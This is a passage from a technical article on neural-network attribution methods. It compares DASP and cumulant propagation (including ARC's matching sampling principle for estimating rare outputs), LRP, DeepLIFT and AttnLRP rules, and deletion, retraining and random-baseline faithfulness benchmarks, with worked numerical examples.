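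DASP also ignores covariances, because the existing method it uses for the later layers propagates only variances. Every first-layer unit receives the same random coalition, so units with similar weights rise and fall together, but the method treats them as independent. Tracking full covariances would address this, but multiplying covariance matrices makes a pass through a layer of d units take on the order of d times as much computation as an ordinary run.

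### How DASP compared with sampling

The full calculation takes two passes for each feature and each coalition size, so the number of passes grows in proportion to n². Each pass takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs because it propagates both a mean and a variance. For 18 features, the total is equivalent to about 1,300 runs, whereas evaluating every coalition would take 262,144. An image of 784 pixels would take about 2.5 million, so Ancona and colleagues use only a few evenly spaced sizes. With ten sizes, the same image takes about 31,000 runs.

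The first test used a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, sex and 16 measurements of the voice. With only 18 features, it was possible to compute exact Shapley values for 100 patients' records, using 262,144 runs of the network for each. DASP was closer to the exact values than Integrated Gradients, occlusion and two versions of DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores backward through the layers, even when DASP used only a few coalition sizes. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP became more accurate than DASP, but only after many more runs.

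The second test used a convolutional network that detects short patterns in DNA sequences of 200 letters. Enumeration was impossible, so Ancona and colleagues ran about 800,000 iterations of sampling for each of 50 sequences and used the result as the reference. Among the methods that need only one or a few backward passes, a mixture of DeepLIFT's rules came closest to the reference, but DASP was closer still. KernelSHAP needed far more runs than DASP to rank the letters as accurately.

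The third network classified MNIST digits, and computing the reference took six million runs. DASP again did much better than the backward methods, and both sampling methods needed far more runs to match it. KernelSHAP did worse than plain permutation sampling here.

These results count against DeepLIFT as a stand-in for Shapley values, but not against Integrated Gradients, which defines attribution differently.

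Sampling eventually becomes more accurate than DASP because DASP's bias remains even after it has used every coalition size. In the three-feature example, DASP's score for a has a bias of 0.037, and the contribution of a in one random order has a standard deviation of 0.373. Permutation sampling therefore matches DASP's accuracy after about 104 orders. Ancona and colleagues' comparison predates LeverageSHAP and OddSHAP, which need fewer runs than the samplers it tested, so sampling would probably overtake DASP sooner today.

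### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep AI systems aligned with human intent, centres its work on whether there is any general reason to expect a calculation from the weights to do as well as sampling. It estimates a network's average output over random inputs. DASP estimates such an average twice for every feature and coalition size, though the average itself is not an attribution.

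ARC is interested in catastrophic behaviour that is too rare to turn up in a sample. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

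The same article proposes the matching sampling principle. Take a network M with parameters θ that receives a context c and a random input x. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G that can match sampling for any θ, given a suitable explanation π of the network's structure. The explanation may be at most a constant multiple of the length of θ. For every tolerance ε, the estimator must take no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

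$$\mathbb{E}_c\Bigl[\bigl(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the mean squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. The context prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer.

Ordinary sampling already meets both requirements. The principle's only new requirement is that the estimator be "mechanistic", a word for which ARC has no formal definition. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average from the network's structure instead of generalizing from the outputs it has seen. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, a rough structural argument suggests an average of 0, and 100 trial inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because the network's structure provides no reason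 to expect the other inputs to behave like those 100.

In a mid-2026 overview, ARC researcher Mike Winer states this as a rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. An estimator may still choose at random which parts to examine. The overview says there is no clear definition yet, so nobody can prove or refute the principle in general, though researchers can check the speed and error in any particular case.

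ARC has tested the idea on several types of randomly generated problems. One is to estimate the probability that a random vector lies on the positive side of all k random planes through the origin. For each plane in turn, the method multiplies a polynomial by the function that is 1 on the plane's positive side and 0 elsewhere, then replaces the product with its best low-degree polynomial approximation. The average of the final polynomial is easy to calculate exactly. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, such methods roughly match or beat sampling on this problem and on counting the solutions of random logical formulas. They fall further behind sampling on the matrix permanent, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs.

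### Cumulant propagation

ARC's method for neural networks is cumulant propagation, which extends moment propagation beyond means and covariances. The first-order cumulants of a set of variables are their means, and the second-order cumulants are their covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure departures from one. The third cumulant of a single variable, κ₃, is the average cube of its deviation from the mean and is positive if the distribution has a long upper tail.

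With κ₃ included, the estimated mean of a ReLU becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(Z)]\approx m\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{m}{s}\right)+s\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{m}{s}\right)-\frac{\kappa_3\,m}{6s^3}\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{m}{s}\right)$$

In the earlier example, |x| has a third cumulant of 0.218. The extra term lowers the estimated mean of ReLU(h₁ + h₂) from 0.824 to 0.802, close to the true mean of 0.798.

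The correction comes from a polynomial approximation of the activation function. For a standard Gaussian input, the best quadratic approximation of the ReLU is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\approx 0.399+0.5\,z+0.199\,(z^2-1)$$

with a typical error of about 0.11. The polynomials 1, z, z² − 1 and so on are the Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other under a Gaussian. They are convenient because the average of a polynomial depends only on a limited number of cumulants. At each activation layer, the method expands the activation function in this way and calculates the cumulants of the outputs from those of the inputs. Linear layers are simpler, since each cumulant transforms by multiplication with the weights, as the covariances do.

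*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this accurately and quickly. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every unit of a layer feeds every unit of the next. The paper studies MLPs with standard Gaussian inputs and independent Gaussian weights, as networks have before training.

Wu and colleagues treat a unit's variance separately from its covariances with other units. In a layer of width d, the correlation between two different units is typically around 1/√d, or 1/16 at width 256. The second term of the covariance series is then about 2% of the first, so the program can drop it. For the same reason, Kuang and Lin's exact covariances would make little difference in wide random networks. But a unit is perfectly correlated with itself, so the later terms matter for its variance.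 For the ReLU of a standard Gaussian, the first term gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, and increasing the width does not reduce that error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the variances exactly. They also keep one summary number from the next order of cumulants whenever the highest order they track is odd. Without these two refinements, the error stopped falling as the networks became wider.

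### A saving that grows with width

One run of a network of width d takes on the order of d² operations, because each layer multiplies by a d × d matrix. Sampling needs on the order of 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of ε², so it takes on the order of d²/ε² operations in total. Wu and colleagues proved that cumulant propagation can reach the same error with on the order of d/ε² operations, a factor of d fewer.

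Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/dᴷ. A direct implementation takes about dᴷ⁺¹ operations, but from the third order on, storing the cumulants more compactly reduces this to dᴷ. Sampling would need dᴷ runs, or dᴷ⁺² operations, to reach the same error. The saving is smaller when the target error is just below what order K − 1 achieves, because the method must then track an extra order, but it is still a factor of d.

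The theorem assumes that the depth is fixed while the width grows, that the activation functions are polynomials, and that the required mean squared error is at most on the order of 1/d². The error is averaged over random weights, so it could be larger for a particular network. Wu and colleagues expect the result to extend to other activation functions, and in their experiments ReLU, GELU and tanh behaved similarly.

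Those experiments used widths up to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. To get the true averages, Wu and colleagues ran about 17 billion samples through each network. At width 256 with four hidden layers, their best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes reaching the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold.

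With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. The error appears to grow roughly as (L/d)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, whereas the error of sampling doesn't depend on depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants could make the estimate worse.

Operation counts are an imperfect guide to running time. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms are often slower than sampling in wall-clock time. Wu and colleagues found that their program spent most of its time on a small share of the operations, which it carries out inefficiently. Their operation counts also leave out repeated work that their program does but an optimized one could avoid. On current graphics processors, the method still beat sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but its relative performance was generally worse than the operation counts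 suggest.

ARC most wants to fix these methods' weakness on deep networks. In May 2026, ARC and the platform AIcrowd opened a contest with a $100,000 prize pool to estimate the averages of random networks with 256 units per layer and, initially, eight hidden layers. The rules allow any method, including sampling.

### Rare outputs

Cumulant propagation has its largest advantage in estimating the probabilities of rare events, where sampling is weakest. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in their four-layer networks with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of a rare event. They allowed third-order cumulant propagation about as many operations as 5,695 sampled runs.

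A sample of that size will usually contain no cases of an event much rarer than one in 5,695, and when it does contain one, the estimate is far too high. For such rare events, guessing zero is better on average than sampling. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer, about one in 570,000. It remained the best method until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695, when no method did much better than guessing zero.

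Its advantage came partly from the third cumulants. One alternative used sampling to estimate the mean and variance of the threshold's input and computed the probability from a Gaussian with those values. This was less accurate because the true distribution was not Gaussian in its tail. Estimating the third cumulant by sampling as well improved accuracy, but calculating it from the weights improved it more.

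On trained models, the earlier evidence points in a different direction. In *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of estimating how often a small trained transformer produces a particular rare output. The most accurate was importance sampling, which deliberately draws inputs that make the output more likely and corrects for doing so:

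$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

Here p is the original distribution of inputs and q the altered one. If an input is a thousand times more common under q, each appearance counts for a thousandth as much. The method did better than activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values or output scores and extends it into the tail. Both beat naive sampling, and the later talk *Low probability estimation* draws the same conclusion about methods that use the model's internals. The better of the two methods is still a form of sampling, since it uses the internals to choose better inputs and then runs the model on them.

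### Trained networks

ARC's guarantees do not cover trained networks, which are the ones people want attributions for. In a random network, the higher cumulants are small because the weights have no pattern. Training can create structure that a method based on low-order cumulants leaves out, and a few of the higher cumulants may then contain most of the information.

Moment propagation can still be useful after training. Ancona and colleagues tested DASP on trained networks and got good approximations, and in 2022 Kirsten Fischer and colleagues used means and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as MNIST. But we still lack a reason to expect the error to stay small in an untested network.

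Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. They estimated the average error with second-order cumulant propagation instead of sampling inputs, and adjusted the weights to reduce it. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights stopped being random. Another possible reason is that random sampling errors partly cancel over many training steps, while a bias in the estimates can push every step the same way.

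ARC plans to record structure as training creates it and pass this record to the estimator as the explanation π. By late 2025 it had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the weights after that layer are trained. The first layer stays random, so these networks are still very different from ordinary trained ones.

Even tiny models have proved difficult to analyze. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters but failed to understand one with 432. Hilton (2026), in the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, set the goal of estimating such a model's loss (its average error on the task) without samples, as accurately as sampling does with the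 same amount of compute, which he called "surprisingly difficult".

As of mid-November 2026, ARC's blog listed no general method that does this for trained networks. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organization's returning executive director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically.

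## Backward rules that need one pass

DASP takes several passes per feature, which is slow for a network with thousands of inputs. The methods most people use on large networks score all the inputs at once. A forward pass records the activations, then a single backward pass carries the output score back through the layers by fixed rules. Handling each layer separately makes these rules fast but also causes most of their errors.

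### Three rules on one network

This small network has two layers, with a bias of −1 in the second:

$$A(a,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(b)-1\bigr)$$

At a = 3 and b = 1, the last ReLU receives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the output is 1. At the baseline (0, 0), it receives −1, so the output is 0. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients happen to agree here, giving 1.5 to a and −0.5 to b.

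Gradient times input multiplies each input by its derivative. All three ReLUs are on, so the derivatives are 1 and −1, and the scores are 3 and −1. The scores sum to 2 instead of 1 because the method leaves out the bias.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the output score, its "relevance", and divides it among the units that produced it. Suppose unit j of a linear layer computes zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + cⱼ, where cⱼ is the bias. The basic rule, the ε-rule, gives input i the relevance

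$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A ReLU passes its relevance back unchanged. In network A, the last sum has a relevance of 1 and consists of 3, −1 and the bias −1. Dividing each by the total of 1 gives 3 to a, −1 to b and −1 to the bias.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which compares every unit's activation with its value at the baseline. In a linear layer, input i contributes wⱼᵢΔxᵢ to the change in zⱼ, and the biases cancel. For a ReLU or another activation with one input, the Rescale rule multiplies these contributions by the slope Δh/Δz, the change in output divided by the change in input. The last ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1/2. The contributions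 of 3 and −1 become 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to the change in output.

### A linear function for one input

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that the three methods have the same form. Each runs ordinary backpropagation with its own slope at every activation h(z), then multiplies the result by the input or by the input's difference from the baseline. A bar marks a value at the baseline.

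| Method | Slope at an activation | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | h′(z) | x |
| LRP, ε-rule | h(z)/z | x |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (h(z) − h(z̄))/(z − z̄) | x − x′ |

Once the slopes are fixed, the network is a linear function with one coefficient per input feature. For network A, the gradient gives a − b − 1, which is correct near (3, 1). Rescale gives 0.5a − 0.5b, which is correct at the input and at the baseline but not at other coalitions. When only a is present, Rescale gives 1.5, but the network outputs 2. A new input generally needs a new linear function. Ancona and colleagues also proved that none of these methods can predict the effect of removing features for every possible subset, unless the network behaves linearly on the task.

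For a ReLU, the LRP slope h(z)/z is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, which is also its derivative. LRP therefore reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) pointed out, provided that ε is negligible and the denominator includes the bias. The equivalence fails for the sigmoid, which outputs about 0.5 near z = 0. At z = 0.01, the LRP slope is about 50, while the derivative is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP gave no meaningful attributions on sigmoid networks.

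LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every activation satisfies h(0) = 0, because all the baseline activations are then zero. In a bias-free ReLU network, all three methods also equal Integrated Gradients, by the exact formula given earlier.

Rescale equals Integrated Gradients for a single unit, since the average derivative between two points is the slope of the line joining them. In deeper networks, Rescale approximates Integrated Gradients. Ancona and colleagues found that the two were very close on most of their image and text models, but not on a recurrent network whose gates multiply activations together.

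### When inputs cancel

DeepLIFT's main advantage over gradients is that it can still assign credit to inputs where the output is flat. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) reaches 1 once the inputs sum to 1. At (1, 1) the gradient is zero, and removing either input alone changes nothing, so gradient times input, LRP and occlusion all give both inputs zero. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives each 0.5. It also avoids sudden jumps in the scores. As x passes 10, the gradient-times-input score for ReLU(x − 10) jumps from 0 to just over 10, while the Rescale score rises gradually from 0.

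Rescale does less well when an input's contributions cancel. For example, a network can compute the minimum of two inputs as a − ReLU(a − b). At a = 3 and b = 1, the ReLU has a slope of 1, so a's two contributions cancel and b gets all the credit. Integrated Gradients gives the same result. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading because the minimum would be 0 if a were 0.

Their second rule, RevealCancel, separates the positive contributions to an activation's input, with sum Δ⁺, from the negative ones, with sum Δ⁻. The positive group gets

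$$\Delta h^+=\tfrac12\bigl[h(\bar z+\Delta^+)-h(\bar z)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[h(\bar z+\Delta^++\Delta^-)-h(\bar z+\Delta^-)\bigr]$$

and the negative group gets the rest of the change. These are the Shapley values of a game with two players, one for each group. Within a group, each input's share is proportional to its contribution. For the minimum at (3, 1), RevealCancel gives 0.5 to each input, the same as the Shapley values.

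For ReLU(2a − b) at (1, 1), Rescale attributes 2 to a and −1 to b, while RevealCancel gives the Shapley values, 1.5 and −0.5. RevealCancel stops being exact when a group has more than one member. For ReLU(2a − b + c) at (1, 1, 1), it gives 1.667, −0.5 and 0.833, while the Shapley values are 1.833, −0.667 and 0.833.

DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT to background data by running it with each record as the baseline and averaging the results. With the records (0, 0) and (1, 1), the Rescale version gives 1 and −0.5 for ReLU(2a − b), compared with exact values of 0.75 and −0.25. Computation grows in proportion to the number of records. Chen and colleagues note that the Rescale rule can also pass scores through a pipeline that combines neural networks with decision trees and linear models, which DASP cannot do. However, its estimates are more biased than DASP's.

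### Why exact layers do not give an exact whole

Better rules for single units would not remove all of this bias. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP multiply slopes from layer to layer, as the chain rule does for derivatives. In a chain of units with one input each, this is correct, because the intermediate changes cancel:

$$\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta h}\cdot\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta x}=\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

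A one-pass backward rule can fail to recover a network's Shapley values when units have several inputs, even if each unit's own Shapley values are exact. For example, a network with inputs a and b can have two hidden units, g = ReLU(a) and h = ReLU(a + b − 1), and the output ReLU(g + h − 1). At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the output is 1 if both features are present and 0 for every other coalition, so each feature's Shapley value is 0.5.

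The layered calculation starts with the last unit, which is on only if g and h are both 1, so each gets 0.5. All of g's share goes to a. Unit h needs both features, so its share splits equally, giving a and b 0.25 each. The totals are 0.75 for a and 0.25 for b.

To divide the credit between g and h, the calculation included the case g = 0 and h = 1. No coalition of a and b can produce this case, because h is 1 only if a is present, and then g is 1 too. The layered method treats hidden units as players that arrive independently, but one feature can switch on several of them at once. Ancona and colleagues cited this failure of the chain rule as a reason for developing DASP, which passes whole coalitions through the network.

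### Different answers for the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues constructed a second network that computes the same function as network A:

$$B(a,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(b)\bigr)$$

The only change is that the bias now comes before the first ReLU. If a is below 1, both networks output 0, and otherwise their last sums are equal. At (3, 1), the input to B's first ReLU rises from −1 to 2 and its output rises from 0 to 2, so Rescale uses a slope of 2/3. The last ReLU's slope is 1, so a gets 3 × 2/3 = 2 and b gets −1.

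| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| LRP, bias in the denominator | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| LRP, bias left out of the denominator | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

Rescale therefore violates implementation invariance, although a table in the survey by Sarpong and Commey lists it as satisfying that axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues say LRP violates it too, but for this pair of networks that is true only of versions that leave the bias out of the denominator. The violation matters in practice because training could produce either network, depending on its random starting point. Two developers whose models users could not tell apart would then publish different explanations.

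### Rules for transformers

Transformers contain operations that the rules so far do not cover. In an attention layer, each position in a text has a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The layer multiplies a position's query by every position's key to get a score for each pair. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the position's output is the weighted sum of the values.

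*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention and normalization as the main reasons gradient-based explanations are unreliable in transformers. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) gives LRP a rule for each of these operations and keeps the ε-rule for linear layers.

**Products.** The derivative of uv with respect to u is v, so gradient times input assigns uv to each factor, which adds up to twice the output. AttnLRP gives each factor half the relevance, which is the Shapley value for a zero baseline. Each attention output is a sum of such products, so AttnLRP first divides the relevance among the products with the ε-rule and then splits each share equally between the two factors.

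**Normalization.** RMSNorm, a common normalization layer, divides each activation by the root mean square of all the activations. For activations of 3 and 4, the divisor is 3.54 and the first output is 0.85. Gradient times input gives 0.54 to the first activation and −0.54 to the second, so the scores sum to zero. The sum is zero for any input because scaling all the activations by the same positive factor leaves the output unchanged. In practice, the layer adds a tiny constant to the divisor, but at typical settings only about a millionth of the relevance passes through.

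AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant, as *XAI for Transformers* had proposed, so the first activation gets the full 0.85. But the second activation gets nothing, even though raising it would lower the output.

**Softmax.** Here AttnLRP keeps the ordinary gradient. Let xᵢ be the scores, sᵢ the weights and dⱼ the derivative of the network's output with respect to sⱼ, and let each weight's relevance be dⱼsⱼ. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the rule from the chain rule:

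$$R_{x_i}=x_i\sum_j d_j\,\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i}=x_i\Bigl(R_{s_i}-s_i\sum_j R_{s_j}\Bigr)$$

The relevance that comes out of the softmax rule usually differs from the relevance that went in. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that softmax gives each of N scores a weight of 1/N even when all the scores are zero, so some of the relevance belongs to this default and not to any score.

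Another weakness of the rule is that its results change when the same constant is added to every score, even though the softmax weights stay the same. With scores of 1 and 0 and a relevance of 1 on the first weight, the rule assigns 0.27 to the first score and 0 to the second. After adding 10 to both scores, it assigns 2.96 and −2.69. This happens because multiplying by xᵢ treats a score of zero as a baseline, while softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

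An earlier version, CP-LRP, avoids the problem by holding the attention weights fixed and passing relevance only through the values. It therefore cannot explain why the layer attended to one word more than another. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares both versions with occlusion on the language model BERT. On short film-review excerpts, the correlation with occlusion was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On full reviews, it was 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP.

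You et al. also proved that AttnLRP's product rule violates implementation invariance. As with DeepSHAP on x₁x₂x₃, the scores depend on which two factors the network multiplies first. They then trained a small attention network without softmax, where the order of two matrix multiplications doesn't affect the output. AttnLRP's scores for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79. A standard transformer has a softmax between these multiplications, so they can't be reordered, and the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

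*Revisiting LRP* assigns relevance to the positional encoding, the part of a transformer's input that records word order, which earlier rules left out. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for elementary operations instead of whole layers, so a new type of layer built from those operations needs no rule of its own.

### Defending a rule on its own terms

A backward rule could explain a prediction well even if it estimates Shapley values poorly. Shapley values depend on how the network responds to mixtures of real and baseline features, some of which may be unlike the training data. LRP uses only the activations that the real input produced.

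A rule can also omit some contributions by design. Suppose a ReLU with a bias of −2 receives contributions of 3 and −2, so its total input is −1 and it stays off, as it does at the baseline. RevealCancel gives 0.5 to the positive contribution and −0.5 to the negative one, which are the exact Shapley values for this unit. Rescale gives zero to both. Shrikumar and colleagues argue that zero is better if inputs too weak to turn the unit on are noise.

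They tested this on simulated DNA sequences with inserted short patterns that bind two proteins. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether both patterns were present. Rescale sometimes gave no positive credit to one of the patterns, even though the task needed both. Using RevealCancel throughout the network fixed this but gave noisier scores. Using Rescale in the convolutional layers, which detect patterns, and RevealCancel in the layer that combines them worked best. On handwritten digits, however, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in any of the layers they tried made the results worse, so the best choice of rules depended on the network and the data.

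Anyone who defends a rule this way can no longer cite the Shapley axioms or closeness to exact Shapley values. The evidence has to come from what the scores predict about the network, and an attractive picture is not enough. Guided backpropagation, for example, runs an ordinary backward pass but discards negative signals at every ReLU. It produces clear images, but Sarpong and Commey describe an experiment in which replacing the network's weights with random numbers left the images looking much the same. In network A, it always gives b a score of zero, although raising b can lower the output.

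LRP has better evidence. Achtibat and colleagues removed patches from ImageNet photographs and measured how much faster a vision transformer's output fell when they removed the highest-scoring patches first rather than last. A larger difference is better. Gradient times input scored 0.80, Integrated Gradients 1.54, KernelSHAP 4.71 and AttnLRP 6.19. AttnLRP doesn't estimate Shapley values, but on this test it did better than KernelSHAP, which does.

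Most of AttnLRP's advantage over the original CP-LRP came from the γ-rule for linear layers, which multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. In network A with γ = 1, the last sum's contributions of 3, −1 and −1 become 6, −1 and −1, so a gets 1.5 and b gets −0.25. The rule limits the very large scores that arise when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. In the photograph test, the γ-rule raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, and the new attention rules added another 0.13.

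No axiom determines γ, and Achtibat and colleagues call adjusting it "crucial" for vision transformers. A fair test therefore has to choose γ on images that aren't used to compare the methods, and has to cover more than one architecture. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 methods on 10 architectures and found that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformer.

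## Benchmarks of faithfulness and what they can show

AttnLRP outperformed KernelSHAP on a test that removes patches of a photograph and measures the change in output. When nobody knows the correct attribution, benchmarks like this one rank methods by a proxy, such as the drop in output, the accuracy of a retrained network or the overlap with an object in the picture. A method can do well on one proxy and badly on another.

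### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test, also called pixel flipping, removes features from the highest score to the lowest and records the output after each step. It follows a single order from the coalition of all features to the empty one. A good ranking should make the output fall early, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. An insertion test starts from the empty coalition and adds the highest-scoring features first, so a larger area is better.

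The linear model f = 3a + 2b + c outputs 6 at (1, 1, 1). With a zero baseline, the Shapley values of a, b and c are 3, 2 and 1. If the dataset means are 1, 0.5 and −1, using them as the baseline gives 0, 1 and 2. Both sets are exact, but they rank the features in opposite orders. The table gives the deletion curve for each order, with the share of features removed, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis.

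| Order of removal | Output, filling with 0 | Area | Output, filling with the mean | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (zero baseline) | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 2.33 | 6, 6, 5, 3 | 5.17 |
| c, b, a (mean baseline) | 6, 5, 3, 0 | 3.67 | 6, 4, 3, 3 | 3.83 |
| Average over all orders | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 3.00 | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 4.50 |

Each attribution has the smaller area under the deletion curve when the test replaces removed features with values from the same baseline that the attribution uses. On the other test, it does worse than a random order, although every score is correct under its own definition. A deletion test can therefore favour one method over another simply because of the replacement values its designer chose.

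*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) modifies RISE, a method that averages a network's output over many random masks, to cope with unnatural inputs, and it modifies the deletion test in a matching way. On the image network ResNet-50, the new version of RISE reduced the area under the deletion curve by 14% on the ordinary test and by 25% on the modified one. The improvement seems real because it appears on both tests, but its size depends on which test is used.

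Every choice of fill affects the result. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring over segments of a photograph. Filling each segment with its own mean colour hid the least from the network, especially when the segments were small and nearly uniform. Using a single colour for every segment hides more, but makes the picture less like the training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared zeros with random noise as the fill and concluded that lost information and unnatural input both lower the output, two effects that the curve alone can't separate.

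The ranking can also depend on how much of the curve is scored. In a comparison from *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Integrated Gradients lowered the output by far the fastest at first but then stalled. The review connects this with adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that mislead a network without removing the evidence for its original answer. The problem did not appear with occlusion or LRP.

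Insertion and deletion tests can rank the same method first and last. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* tested eleven methods, including Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse heat map. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165). Guided IG, a variant of Integrated Gradients, was best on deletion and seventh on insertion. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM highlights whole regions, which are recognizable on a blank background but disrupt a picture more slowly when removed than scattered pixels do. Grad-CAM's insertion result didn't carry over to microscope pictures of blood cells, where it came last on both tests.

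### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to deal with unnatural inputs. It replaces the highest-scoring pixels of each image, according to that image's own attribution, with a mean value. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, so they are no longer unfamiliar to the network being tested. If the attributions found the important pixels, the new network should be less accurate.

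*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) applies a version of this test to tabular data. The test averages the attributions over the training data to rank the features once, then replaces the same top features with their means in every record. Katakam compared five methods on census income data (104 features) and credit card default data (23 features), removing up to half of the features. The areas under the accuracy curve ranged only from 0.3940 to 0.4005 on the census data and from 0.3743 to 0.3834 on the credit data. Katakam's method came last on the census data and third on the credit data.

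Since the curves run from 0 to 0.5, doubling the area under a curve gives the average accuracy. On the census data this average was 79% to 80%, compared with 81.5% before any removal. Removing up to half of the features hardly reduced the new networks' accuracy, so the test was unlikely to separate the methods.

A more basic limit is that retraining measures how replaceable a feature is in the data, while faithfulness concerns the network that made the prediction. If income and education carry much of the same information, a network trained without income can use education instead. Income then looks unimportant, even if the original network relied on it heavily. Because Katakam's version uses one ranking for the whole dataset, it also can't show whether any individual explanation is right.

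### Comparison with a random ranking

Another way to handle the damage that removal causes is to inflict the same damage on randomly chosen features. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, short for Intervention-Consistent Explanation, did this for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens (words or pieces of words) with the highest scores, removed the rest, and measured the share of the prediction that survived:

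$$\frac{s(\text{kept tokens})-s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text})-s(\text{empty text})}$$

In one example, a model gives a short film review a 78% probability of being positive. With only the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 72%, and with an empty text it is 50%. The two words therefore preserve 0.22 of the 0.28 increase over the empty text, or 79%. The calculation is then repeated with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. If the chosen words do better than 46 of these sets, the win rate is 92%. A random ranking would average about 50%.

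The study removed tokens either by deletion, which shortens the text, or by retrieval infill, which replaces them with passages from other examples after filtering out words that would give away the answer. It scored tokens by attention weight and by gradient, and used 500 examples from each of four English datasets.

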